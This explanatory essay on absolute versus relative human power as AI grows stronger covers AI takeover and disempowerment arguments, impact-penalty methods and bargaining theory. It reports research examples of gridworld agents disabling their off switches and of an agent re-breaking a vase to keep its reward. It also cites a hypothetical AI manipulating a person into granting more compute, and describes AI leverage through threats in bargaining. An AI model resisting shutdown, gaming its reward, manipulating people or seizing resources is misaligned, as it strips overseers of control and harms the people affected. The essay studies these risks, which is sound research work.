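# Absolute versus relative power in protecting people's options from AI

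## What is the difference between absolute and relative power?

An agent's absolute power is how well it can attain a range of goals, regardless of how well others can attain theirs. Its relative power is that ability compared with another agent's. The distinction matters in AI safety because some proposals protect only people's absolute power, by penalising an AI system for reducing what people can do. If an AI became a thousand times more capable while every person could still do everything they could before, people's absolute power would be unchanged, but their power relative to the AI would have fallen.

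A person's options, or what they "can do", are the outcomes they can bring about, with certainty or with some probability, if they choose to try. A patient with access to a drug that works half the time has the option of a 50% chance of recovery, even if they never take the drug. So in the puzzle, each person can still bring about every outcome they could before, with at least the same probability.

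Absolute and relative power can move in opposite directions. Suppose a person and an AI are each scored on how well they could do, on average, over the same list of goals, such as growing food, building a house or winning a lawsuit. Both start at 10. Later the AI scores 10,000, and the person, who now has better medicine and cheaper tools, scores 12. The person's absolute power has risen by a fifth, but their relative power, measured as their share of the combined total, has fallen from a half to about 0.12 percent. If a disaster instead takes the person from 10 to 8 and the AI from 10 to 2, the person can do less than before but holds 80 percent of the total.

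Relative power can also be measured as a ratio, a share, a difference or a rank, and the choice can determine whether a person has gained or lost ground. Suppose the person's power rises from 10 to 20 while the AI's rises from 20 to 35. The person's power goes from 50 to 57 percent of the AI's, but the gap between them widens from 10 to 15, and the person ranks second both times.

The recent growth in AI capabilities makes the thousandfold figure more plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would take 40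 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results with much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Progress is uneven, though. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

A thousandfold longer time horizon would not be a thousandfold gain in capability, either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, the way each extra degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. If that is right, the "thousand" in the puzzle and the scores in the example are both placeholders. The puzzle still holds, because it needs only a very large gain for the AI and no loss for anyone else. But ratios and shares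 mean little without a scale to compute them on.

### Power-to and power-over

The scores above measure power-to, the capacity to bring things about. Political scientists have often meant power-over, the capacity to get another agent to do what it otherwise would not. The standard source is *The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957), which illustrates the idea with traffic. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they drive there anyway. A policeman has power over drivers when he makes them turn left or right at a junction where most would have gone straight ahead.

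Dahl measured this kind of power as a difference between two probabilities. Suppose there is 1 chance in 100 that a student called Jones will read a certain book over the holidays if left alone, and 99 in 100 if his teacher threatens to fail him for not reading it. The teacher's power to get Jones to read the book by making this threat is 0.98. If a polite request left the chance at 1 in 100, the teacher's power to get him to read it by asking politely would be zero.

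Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (2002) is about power-to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Morriss treats power as a disposition, a potential that its holder may never realise. A strong swimmer who stays on the beach can still swim. By the same reasoning, an AI has all of its power-to even before it uses any of it.

Theorists disagree about how the two notions fit together. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) describes one camp that reduces all social power to power over others and a rival camp that starts from the power to effect outcomes. Some theorists hold that power-over is one kind of power-to, the capacity to impose one's will, and others think the word "power" has two unrelated meanings here. Pamela Pansardi has argued that both are aspects of a single concept, since people mostly get things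 done through other people. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss agreed that people depend on one another a great deal but considered this a fact about the world that doesn't change the concept of power as an ability. Even on Morriss's view, this dependence matters for AI, because if most of what a person can do requires other people's cooperation, an AI with power over those other people can alter the person's options without dealing with the person.

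Power-to and power-over are worth distinguishing because one party can have much more power-to than another without having any power over it. Dahl required some connection between two parties before one could have power over the other, so an AI with no link to a person has no power over that person, however strong it is.

An actor can exercise power-over without removing anyone's options. The threat to Jones does remove one, because he can no longer skip the book and pass the course. But Dahl also imagined a president who promises judgeships to five key senators, after which the chances are 9 in 10 that the Senate will let a veto stand. If the Senate would otherwise have overridden the veto, the president has power over the Senate. Yet the senators can still vote as they could before, and the promise has given them an additional option. A rule that protected the options of the people an AI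 deals with would therefore apply to the threat but not to the promise.

Comparing amounts of power-over has the same problem with scales that Lewis finds in AI capability. Dahl could get each of ten students to take an exam on a Friday afternoon, when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought it was impossible to say who had more power unless one was willing to treat the two relationships as comparable. He knew of no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one figure.

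### Three ways to lose power to an AI

It would be convenient if a gain in power for AI simply were a loss for humans. The philosopher Adam Bales examined that idea and rejected it. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, begins by separating three forms that human disempowerment could take:

- **Domination** is subjection to illegitimate power-over. The word "illegitimate" matters: a basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions, with the team's consent and for its good, has power over the players without dominating them.
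- **Incapacitation** is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding something meaningful to do.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of the influence it would otherwise have over how civilisation develops. Rule by a human dictator would not count, since a human would still be deciding.

In the terms used above, incapacitation is a loss of absolute power, and a person could suffer it with no AI involved. Disenfranchisement is closer to a loss of relative power, because many agents shape a civilisation together and one agent's influence over the result tends to shrink as another's grows.

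Bales argues that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it, because "power" can mean either domination or power-to, the ability to do things. Domination requires a loser, but several parties can gain power-to at once. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and so become able to do more, and the patients become able to do more as well. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and similar resources are useful for almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. Bales therefore objects that the meaning of "power" changes partway through the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. An AI's gain in power does not by itself entail domination, incapacitation or disenfranchisement.

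The argument needs further premises to get from AI systems gaining power to people losing it, and Bales describes two ways this could happen. In one, AI systems take control of people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. The systems would have to be strong enough to control humans but weak enough to have some use for human work or some reason to fear human resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and is unsure that it exists. The argument is also simplest if force serves the AI better than trade. That is far from certain, because force invites retaliation and trade often gets the same goods with fewer resources.

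An AI can also reduce people's options by acquiring resources, such as land, energy and factories, that people may then no longer be able to use. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because the AI can deprive people without controlling them. The danger depends on how much the AI's goals demand. A system built to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs very little, while one built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more.

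Bales concluded in April 2024 that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI with unlimited goals, and he called the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. METR's figures have since strengthened his premise about capability, but they are not evidence about whether AI systems will have unlimited goals or would gain more by force than by trade.

One of Bales's scenarios comes close to the opening puzzle. Humans keep most of the Earth's resources and have a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. No one on Earth has to be less able to live well. Bales still classes humanity as largely disenfranchised, because it has no say in most of what happens. He grants that some would refuse to call this disempowerment, and he thinks the choice of word is hard to separate from whether the outcome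 is bad. The loss is odd because humans do not hold the galaxy now, so they lose only influence they might have had later.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental improvements in AI could disenfranchise people without a takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, it can weaken the ways people now steer these systems, such as voting and consumer choice.

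### Why a designer would protect options

An AI's designer wants it to serve people's goals but usually can't write those goals down. A goal here is a rule that scores each possible course of events. A goal's attainable utility is the score an agent could expect to reach if it pursued that goal from the present state. A designer who doesn't know which goal is right can still ask whether an action leaves many goals as attainable as before.

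An impact penalty turns that question into an incentive: the designer subtracts an amount from the AI's reward when its action changes what can be attained. To measure that change, the penalty needs a baseline to compare with the result of the action. What would have happened if the AI had done nothing is a more natural baseline than the world as it stood at the start. Comparing with the starting state can penalise a robot for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

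*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the main argument for this approach. It describes designers who write a reward function for a factory robot, watch the robot and correct the function when the robot does something wrong. The correction comes too late if the robot has already wrecked an expensive machine. But a machine that can make many kinds of widget is useful for many goals, and spilled paint hinders every goal that requires a clean floor. Damage that hinders so many goals will probably hinder the correct one too. So an AI that preserves the ability to pursue a wide range of arbitrary goals will often preserve the ability to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has told it what that is.

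The argument depends on different goals relying on the same means, and Turner and colleagues tested this in very small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to reach a target without pushing a crate into a corner from which nothing could retrieve it. The researchers generated the protected goals at random, so they contained no information about crates or anything else the designers cared about. If goals had little in common, the agent would have needed an enormous number of them before one happened to resemble "leave the crate retrievable", but five were enough. This is good evidence for worlds of a few dozen squares with one learning agent, but much weaker evidence for an economy, where some people's goals conflict with other people's.

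Turner and colleagues' penalty protects the AI's own ability to pursue goals, on the reasoning that its designers will want to redirect it later. It also penalizes the AI for becoming more able, because an AI that avoids being switched off has increased what it can attain. The same reasoning applies more directly to people. They have many goals and change their minds, and a designer knows only a few of those goals, so the cautious course is to leave each person able to pursue whatever they turn out to want. A penalty based on that idea alone compares what each person can attain after the AI acts with what they could have attained had it done nothing. If everyone can do exactly as much either way, the penalty is zero, however capable the AI becomes.

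## What do penalties for lost options measure?

The main proposals for penalising lost options differ in whose options they count. Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability measure what the AI itself can do, as a stand-in for what people may want done later. Two other proposals measure what people and other agents can get. The difference matters when an AI grows stronger while everyone else keeps their options, because only the AI's abilities change.

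### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues call their penalty attainable utility preservation. It works alongside an ordinary task reward, R. The designers also choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and at every step the AI compares each action it could take with doing nothing. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total score the AI could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

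Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the AI's reward for the action becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The division expresses the change as a proportion of what the AI could attain by doing nothing, so the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. The designers choose the penalty's weight, λ. A high λ suits designers who suspect that R is badly wrong.

Every Q in the formula describes the AI, and people appear only as part of the world it acts on. An AI that breaks a machine is penalised because the AI itself can no longer use it. The penalty is a reasonable stand-in for human losses as long as the AI and people rely on the same things, but it becomes a worse one as their abilities diverge. For example, an AI that had memorised every repair manual would be penalised very little for burning the printed copies, even if the people who needed them lost a lot.

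The vertical bars mean that the AI is penalized for gains as well as losses, including the gain from avoiding being switched off. In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world, where the agent had two steps to disable its off switch. An agent penalized for any change left the switch alone, while one penalized only for losses disabled it.

Penalising gains also discourages the AI from growing more powerful. Money, computing power and general skill raise what an AI could attain on nearly every goal, and the penalty adds those increases together. But it applies only to growth caused by the AI's own actions. If a developer moves an AI to a data centre ten times the size, and would have done so whatever the AI did, its abilities rise equally whether or not it acts, so the penalty is zero. This is a large gap for the thousandfold case, because the growth that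 METR measured came from companies releasing new models, and a penalty on each model's own actions would not have covered it.

The penalty can also fail to limit growth in power that the AI itself brings about. The formula tracks only one system's abilities, and that system's influence can grow in ways the formula doesn't measure. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed the field and found that penalties tied to an AI's own abilities discourage it more robustly from losing abilities than from gaining them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) showed that the method also worked in larger simulated environments derived from Conway's Game of Life, but stated that it does not reliably prevent AI agents from seeking power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied the same form of penalty to language-model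 agents, replacing the Q values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models.

### Relative reachability

Relative reachability counts states of the world instead of goals. A state is a full description of a simulated world, such as where the robot is, where the box is and whether the vase is broken. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

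R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps the AI needs to get from x to y and γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90 and an unreachable one scores 0. With γ at 1, the score is simply the AI's chance of ever getting there.

If x is the present state, b the baseline state and n the number of possible states, the penalty is

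(1/n) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0),

summed over every state y. This is the average fall in reachability compared with the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

Relative reachability measures the AI's absolute power. "Relative" means relative to the baseline state, and the formula doesn't compare the AI with a person or any other agent. The penalty also doesn't limit how much power the AI can gain, since an AI that can reach every state at least as easily as from the baseline state incurs no penalty, however many new states it can reach.

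Krakovna and colleagues introduced the average over states to fix an earlier penalty, which depended only on whether the AI could get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible act brought that penalty to its maximum, so an AI that had broken one of a hundred vases had no reason to spare the rest. With the average, the penalty grows with each further vase the AI breaks, because more states become unreachable.

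They also compared versions that penalised only losses with versions that penalised any change, including gains. With a baseline in which the AI had never acted, only the versions that penalised losses alone disabled the off switch, which agrees with Turner and colleagues' result. But they noted that penalising gains to limit the AI's power can also hold it back from improvements that people want.

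Much of this early work was about which baseline to compare an agent's effects with. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry human. An agent that compared the present with the starting state took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would have made the starting state unreachable. Comparing with a world where the agent had never acted fixed this but caused a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues therefore both favoured a stepwise baseline, which compares the AI's action at each step with doing nothing from then on.

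Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later derived a similar measure from the idea that an AI's owner may want it to do something else afterwards. The AI earns a bonus for its ability to complete possible later tasks, so this measure still concerns the AI's own abilities. In a world without chance events, the bonus for each task is the smaller of what the AI could achieve from the present state and what it could have achieved from the baseline state. The AI therefore gains nothing by making tasks easier than they would have been by default.

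### Penalties that count other agents

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, objected that such measures consider only how an AI's actions affect its own future abilities. They proposed to count the effect on others. In their basic setting the AI works alone until it has finished, and then other agents act. For each of these agents, V(s) is the total reward it can expect when it starts from state s. The designers don't need to know exactly who the others are or what they want, but they do need a list of possible functions V and a probability P(V) for each. When the AI finishes in state s′, having begun in state s₀, it receives the bonus

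γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)).

The caring coefficient α₂ sets how much the AI weighs others against its own task, and γ discounts later rewards. The min caps the AI's credit at what others could expect at the start. If someone could expect 0.6 at the start and the AI leaves them with 0.4, it loses credit for the missing 0.2. If it leaves them with 0.9, it still gets credit for only 0.6. So the AI has a reason not to make others worse off but no reason to make them better off.

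Alamdari and colleagues illustrated the cap with agents who each want to play with a doll. An AI with the uncapped bonus moved the doll closer to most of them. With the cap, the AI left the doll in place, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent on the far side.

In these worlds, the AI could be considerate of others while giving up little reward. In another experiment two agents needed the same key to finish a job, and this time the AI received a share of the other agent's actual reward, with no cap. When that share was zero, the AI kept the key, scoring −24 and leaving the other agent with −123. When the share was just over one ninetieth, it returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 point to −25 and raised the other agent's by 90 points to −33. It is hard to infer much about real economies from this, since the researchers built the world so that returning a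 key barely reduced the AI's score. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) have since presented the same approach as a way for AI agents to respect people with differing values.

Alamdari and colleagues assume that the other agents follow their existing habits, so V measures what an agent can expect to get by carrying on as usual, which does not always reflect its options. V equals attainable utility only if the agent is already pursuing its goal as well as it can. V is also a total, so the bonus would stay the same if an AI ruined someone's garden but made up for it with some other benefit.

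The bonus has no term for the AI's power. The AI's full reward includes a term for its own task, but that term increases when the AI succeeds. If the task is to earn money, growing richer raises the AI's reward, and no other term lowers it unless someone else's V falls below its starting level.

### Non-obstruction

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the work on attainable utility preservation, has also proposed a condition on the human side, which he calls non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if switching it on lowers people's attainable utility for none of them. For every goal P in the set,

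Vₚ(AI on) ≥ Vₚ(AI off),

where Vₚ is people's attainable utility for P. The calculation uses what people would really do in pursuit of P, mistakes included, so it allows for the limits of human skill.

Suppose a homeowner can paint a house blue or green, and an AI, once switched on, will paint it gold. The homeowner could never have afforded gold. The AI still obstructs anyone who would have preferred blue or green, because their preference no longer affects the result. An AI that gave the homeowner money and then shut itself off would obstruct neither choice. The set of goals can't include every goal, because switching on any AI obstructs the goal of never switching one on. The designer therefore has to decide which goals deserve protection.

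Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analysed non-obstruction mathematically. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking for as long as possible. The chatbot acts, the user may then ask it to shut down, and it obeys or doesn't. In their version, an AI is non-obstructive if, across a range of changes in what the user wants, the user can expect to do at least as well with the AI as by having it shut down at that point. They proved that this is equivalent to the AI having two properties: it always shuts down when asked (obedience), and it ensures that the user asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them than stopping (the user's vigilance). The equivalence covers changes in the user's values that leave this vigilance intact.

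The comparison with shutdown leaves a loophole because the shutdown comes after the AI has already acted. Suppose an AI has taken over a city's electricity supply so thoroughly that the residents' expected utility is 10 with the AI running and −50 without it. A vigilant resident would never ask for shutdown, so the AI passes the comparison. Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a further condition, caution, which this AI fails. Caution requires people's expected utility after a shutdown to be at least zero, the neutral level.

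An AI can accumulate power even if it is obedient and cautious and keeps its user vigilant. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. This AI can still meet the conditions of obedience, caution and vigilance as long as the cure outweighs the harm, because the added computing power matters only through its effect on the person's utility.

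Joe Collman objected that non-obstruction also protects people's mistakes. If, without the AI, people would hurriedly remake the world to suit enthusiasts for 1980s hairstyles and later regret it, they would still score extremely well on that one goal. If the goal is in the protected set, a non-obstructive AI must match that score, even when giving up a little of it would bring large gains on every other goal. By the same logic, the AI might have to withhold useful advice. People might have a plan that is ideal for one goal but only 40 percent as good as it could be for another, and not yet know which goal is theirs. If the AI knows a plan that is 99 percent as good for the first goal and much better for the second, non-obstruction forbids telling them, because they would then do slightly worse on the first.

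Collman also pointed out that the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of human skill. If the estimate is too high, an AI could still pass after leaving people in a position from which only a flawless plan would succeed.

Turner replied that non-obstruction is a way to understand why people want AI systems they can correct, not a rule for an AI to apply. He considered the human side of the calculation far too hard to compute, and he doubted that people's abilities without the AI would be as lopsided as in the hairstyle case. But he agreed that the strict condition has the problem Collman described, and he suggested allowing a small margin. People might, for example, have to keep at least 98 percent of what they could have attained on each goal. That seems a sensible repair for a single AI, but with many AIs the losses could compound. If ten systems arrived one after another, and each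 was compared with the world the last one left behind, people could end up with about 82 percent of what they started with.

### A worked example

Suppose a town lets an AI run its farms, clinics and power supply. Before deployment, the AI exists but runs nothing. Afterwards, the town lives as well as before, but residents have gradually forgotten how to do the work themselves. The invented figures below give the chance of attaining a goal, averaged over the same list of goals for people and for the AI.

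| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| People's expected options (the AI behaves as forecast) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People's stand-alone options (someone withdraws the AI) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| People's worst-case options (the AI acts against them) | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| The AI's own ability | 0.30 | 0.95 |

To keep the calculations short, we treat deployment as a single action by the AI. We assume that doing nothing would have left the "before" figures unchanged, and that each average holds for every person and every goal. Each goal is worth 1 if attained, and λ, γ and α₂ are all 1. For relative reachability, each goal is a state to reach.

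| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | (0.95 − 0.30) ÷ 0.30 | 2.17 |
| The same, penalising only losses | max(0.30 − 0.95, 0) ÷ 0.30 | 0 |
| Relative reachability | max(0.30 − 0.95, 0) | 0 |
| Capped human returns, AI behaves as forecast | 0.50 − min(0.50, 0.50) | 0 |
| Capped human returns, AI withdrawn | 0.50 − min(0.20, 0.50) | 0.30 |
| Capped human returns, AI hostile | 0.45 − min(0.02, 0.45) | 0.43 |
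| Non-obstruction, compared with never switching the AI on | 0.50 ≥ 0.50 | Pass |
| Non-obstruction, compared with a later shutdown | 0.50 ≥ 0.20 | Pass |
| Caution, with 0.50 as the neutral level | 0.20 ≥ 0.50 | Fail |

Attainable utility preservation gives by far the largest penalty. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty would be 1.45, enough to outweigh a task reward of 1. But it would be just as large if the residents had learned from the AI and their stand-alone figure had risen to 0.90. The penalty measures the AI's absolute power, so it doesn't show whether the AI gained that power at people's expense or alongside them.

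The capped human returns, by contrast, don't account for the AI's power. All three results would be unchanged if the AI's own figure had stayed at 0.30. No measure in the table compares the AI's power with the humans', so none measures relative power.

Alamdari and colleagues' basic setting is closest to the row with a penalty of 0.30, because the other agents start only after the AI has finished. In their setting where everyone acts at once, the AI's reward depends on what others receive while it is running, and the residents' unchanged 0.50 would not affect it. The row for a hostile AI extends their formula. Their own worst-case version uses the possible V with the lowest value, such as the worst-off person's, and does not assume that the AI turns against anyone.

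Oddly, when the comparison is with a later shutdown, the AI satisfies the condition more easily the more the residents come to need it. Before deployment, having the AI and shutting it down are equally good, at 0.50 each, so the AI only just passes. After deployment, it passes by 0.30.

### What decides whether a penalty detects the change

The same capped formula gives 0 if we assume the AI behaves as forecast, 0.30 if it leaves and 0.43 if it turns hostile. A penalty on expected options relies on the forecast being right. A penalty on stand-alone options also measures dependence on the AI, and one on worst-case options measures exposure to a hostile AI, though this makes the AI somewhat less useful.

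The baseline also assumes a default behaviour, which is doing nothing. This is harmless for a robot standing in a corner, but it causes a blackout if the AI runs a town's power supply. Krakovna and colleagues raised the same problem with a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The AI then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Once people depend on an AI, a stepwise baseline can leave a great deal of harm unpenalised for the same reason.

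The size of the penalty depends on its time horizon, because the residents lose their skills gradually. Suppose their stand-alone figure is 0.47 after one year and falls to 0.20 only after ten. A penalty calculated one year ahead is then 0.03 instead of 0.30, which would hardly deter an AI with a worthwhile task.

Short horizons caused failures even in gridworlds. In the off-switch test, the AI could disable the switch now or wait one step and still disable it. The simplest version of Turner and colleagues' agent compared only those two choices, which gives a penalty of 1, and it disabled the switch. Comparing a disabled switch with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250 at the discount rate they used. The version that passed looked several steps ahead.

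A stepwise penalty can fail even when it includes a forecast of each action's effects. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an agent that must open a door to go to a shop, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise penalty with a forecast penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on a broken vase is the default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty and the agent leaves it open. Comparing outcomes with a world in which the agent never acted would give it a reason to close the door, but that same baseline led an agent to smash the vase it had rescued. In the town, a stepwise penalty might similarly count against the AI once, when it takes over the clinics, and give it no reason afterwards to keep human doctors in practice.

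An average can hide losses. Suppose deployment raises V from 0.50 to 0.70 for half the residents and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.30 for the other half. The average is still 0.50, so a penalty based on it would be zero. Alamdari and colleagues' formula caps each V before averaging, so the gains don't cancel the losses and the penalty is 0.10. A count of people's options can also hide losses, because one option can replace another without changing the total.

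The list of goals can also determine whether a penalty reflects relative power. If the list covers only goals such as being fed, housed and treated when ill, the AI's rise from 0.30 to 0.95 would not necessarily lower anyone's chances. But if it includes winning a dispute with the AI's owner over a piece of land, the residents' chances on that goal would probably fall as the AI grew stronger, and even a penalty on expected options would apply.

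## How does a stronger AI change what people can get in a bargain?

A stronger AI can leave people with a worse deal without removing anything they could do on their own. Many things people want from an AI depend on its agreement, and the two sides have to divide what they gain by cooperating. The division depends on how well each side could manage without the other, how long each can wait, and what harm each could do. An AI can improve its position on all three while people's position stays the same.

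### The disagreement point

The mathematician John Nash published the standard theory of bargaining in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets while there is no agreement. If the parties receive u₁ and u₂ from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ without one, the Nash solution is the deal that makes the product

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible. When the parties are dividing a sum of money and value every unit of it equally, this amounts to a simple rule: each takes its disagreement payoff, and they split the rest evenly.

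Suppose a person and an AI can produce 100 together, and each would get 10 without a deal. If each takes 10 and they split the remaining 80 equally, both end up with 50. Then the AI improves and could get 60 without a deal, while the person could still get only 10. Now 30 remains to split, so the AI gets 75 and the person gets 25. The person can still do everything alone that they could before, but they get half as much from the deal.

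A more capable AI would probably make cooperation more productive as well. If the total also grows to 300, 230 remains after each side takes its disagreement payoff. The AI gets 175 and the person gets 125. The person's share has fallen from 50 to 42 percent, but the amount has more than doubled. In general, the person gets

(total − AI's disagreement payoff + person's disagreement payoff) ÷ 2.

So the person loses if the AI's disagreement payoff grows by more than the total does, and gains if the total grows by more.

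Wealth alone doesn't improve the AI's terms under this rule. If the AI earns 1,000 from other work whether or not it deals with this person, its gain from the deal is unchanged and the person still gets 50. Only income the AI would give up by making the deal improves its terms. An AI that can run many copies of itself may rarely have to give up one job to take another.

The ability to do harm can improve the AI's terms. In 1953 Nash extended the theory to let each party commit in advance to what it will do if talks fail. Suppose the AI in the original case can commit to destroying the person's 10 without losing anything itself. The person's disagreement payoff falls to 0 and their share of the deal falls from 50 to 45, even though the AI never carries out the threat. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) stresses that this works only if the commitment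 is real. If the AI would not want to carry out the threat when the time came, the person could ignore it.

### Outside options

A disagreement payoff is easy to confuse with an outside option, which is what a party gets by leaving the negotiation for good. Unlike a disagreement payoff, an outside option often has no effect on the deal.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled this kind of bargaining in 1982 as a series of alternating offers. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. Both would rather have their money sooner. If they are equally patient and the delays are short, they divide the gain equally.

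Suppose the AI in the original case could leave for good and get 40 elsewhere. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed that an option like this does not change the split. The AI gets 50 by staying, so the person knows it would not leave for 40. If the AI could get 60 elsewhere, the person would have to offer it 60 to stay and would keep 40.

The same 60 is therefore worth more to the AI as a disagreement payoff, which left the person with only 25. An AI that can earn 60 for as long as the dispute lasts has a stronger position than one that can get it only by abandoning this deal for another partner. Economists had often ignored the difference and put outside options straight into Nash's formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two methods in *An outside option experiment*, and the prediction that small outside options don't matter performed well against the conventional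 one. The two theories are compatible, though. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that alternating offers lead towards Nash's solution if one chooses the right disagreement point.

The result also assumes that a party can leave only after hearing an offer and refusing it. If the party making an offer can also leave as soon as the other refuses, it may be able to make a credible final offer. In theory, whoever makes the first offer then gets significantly more, and the experiment in *Opting Out* (Sloof 2005) broadly supported this. An AI negotiating with thousands of people online could probably end a conversation at any time.

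The AI may also have to bargain for its outside option. Suppose an AI can sell a service to only one of two customers, who value it at 100 and 60. The usual prediction is a price of 60, because the AI can threaten to go to the other customer. But Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, proved that any price from 50 to 100 is possible when the parties are very patient. The price depends on what the parties expect to happen after a negotiation fails. If both customers expect the AI to keep returning to whichever customer just refused it, they have little reason to compete, and the price can be as low as 50. Abreu and Manea also identified two restrictions on these expectations that together bring the price back to 60.

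Patience can greatly affect what each party gets, even if neither has an outside option. In Rubinstein's model, when the delays between offers are short and neither side gets anything before they agree, each side's share is proportional to the other side's discount rate. If a person discounts the future by 10 percent a year and an AI by 1 percent, the AI gets about 91 percent of the total. A person who needs money for rent is in a weak position against an AI that can wait for years.

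### Which measures register the loss

The table applies these changes to the original deal one at a time, except that the third row builds on the second. The last two columns show the person's stand-alone option, if the AI withdraws, and their worst-case option, if the AI is hostile.

| The AI's position | Person's expected payoff | Person's share | Stand-alone | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
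| Original deal | 50 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Disagreement payoff of 60 | 25 | 25% | 10 | 10 |
| The same, and the total grows to 300 | 125 | 42% | 10 | 10 |
| Outside option of 40 | 50 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Outside option of 60 | 40 | 40% | 10 | 10 |
| Can destroy the person's 10 | 45 | 45% | 10 | 0 |

A penalty on lost expected options would apply to every fall below 50. A penalty on stand-alone options would apply to none of them, because the person can always get 10 without the AI. A worst-case penalty would apply only to the threat. The person's share falls even in the row where the person is 75 better off, and in every other row except the one with an outside option of 40.

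Even a penalty on expected options would miss these losses if a developer's upgrade caused them, because the person would get 25 whether or not the AI acted. Non-obstruction could miss them too, because 25 is still more than the 10 the person would get if nobody ever switched the AI on.

The table also shows that the opening puzzle is ambiguous when it assumes people keep every option they had. If "get 50 by dealing with the AI" counts as an option, then an AI that will now pay only 25 has removed it, and the assumption is false. If only what the person can do without the AI's consent counts, the assumption is true, but the person can still lose half their income from the deal.

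### Evidence from people and AI agents

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013), Anbarci and Feltovich found that people responded to changes in disagreement payoffs only about half as much as Nash's theory predicts. Their subjects bargained repeatedly, with changing partners and randomly assigned disagreement payoffs. At that rate, the person in the example would lose about 12 instead of 25 when the AI's disagreement payoff rose to 60. But a simple model in which people care about one another's payoffs could explain the study's main results, and an AI without such concern might use its full bargaining advantage.

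Some earlier language models were poor at using an advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The researchers varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. The models mostly opened at the same extreme prices under all these conditions, and some conceded more when they had the stronger position.

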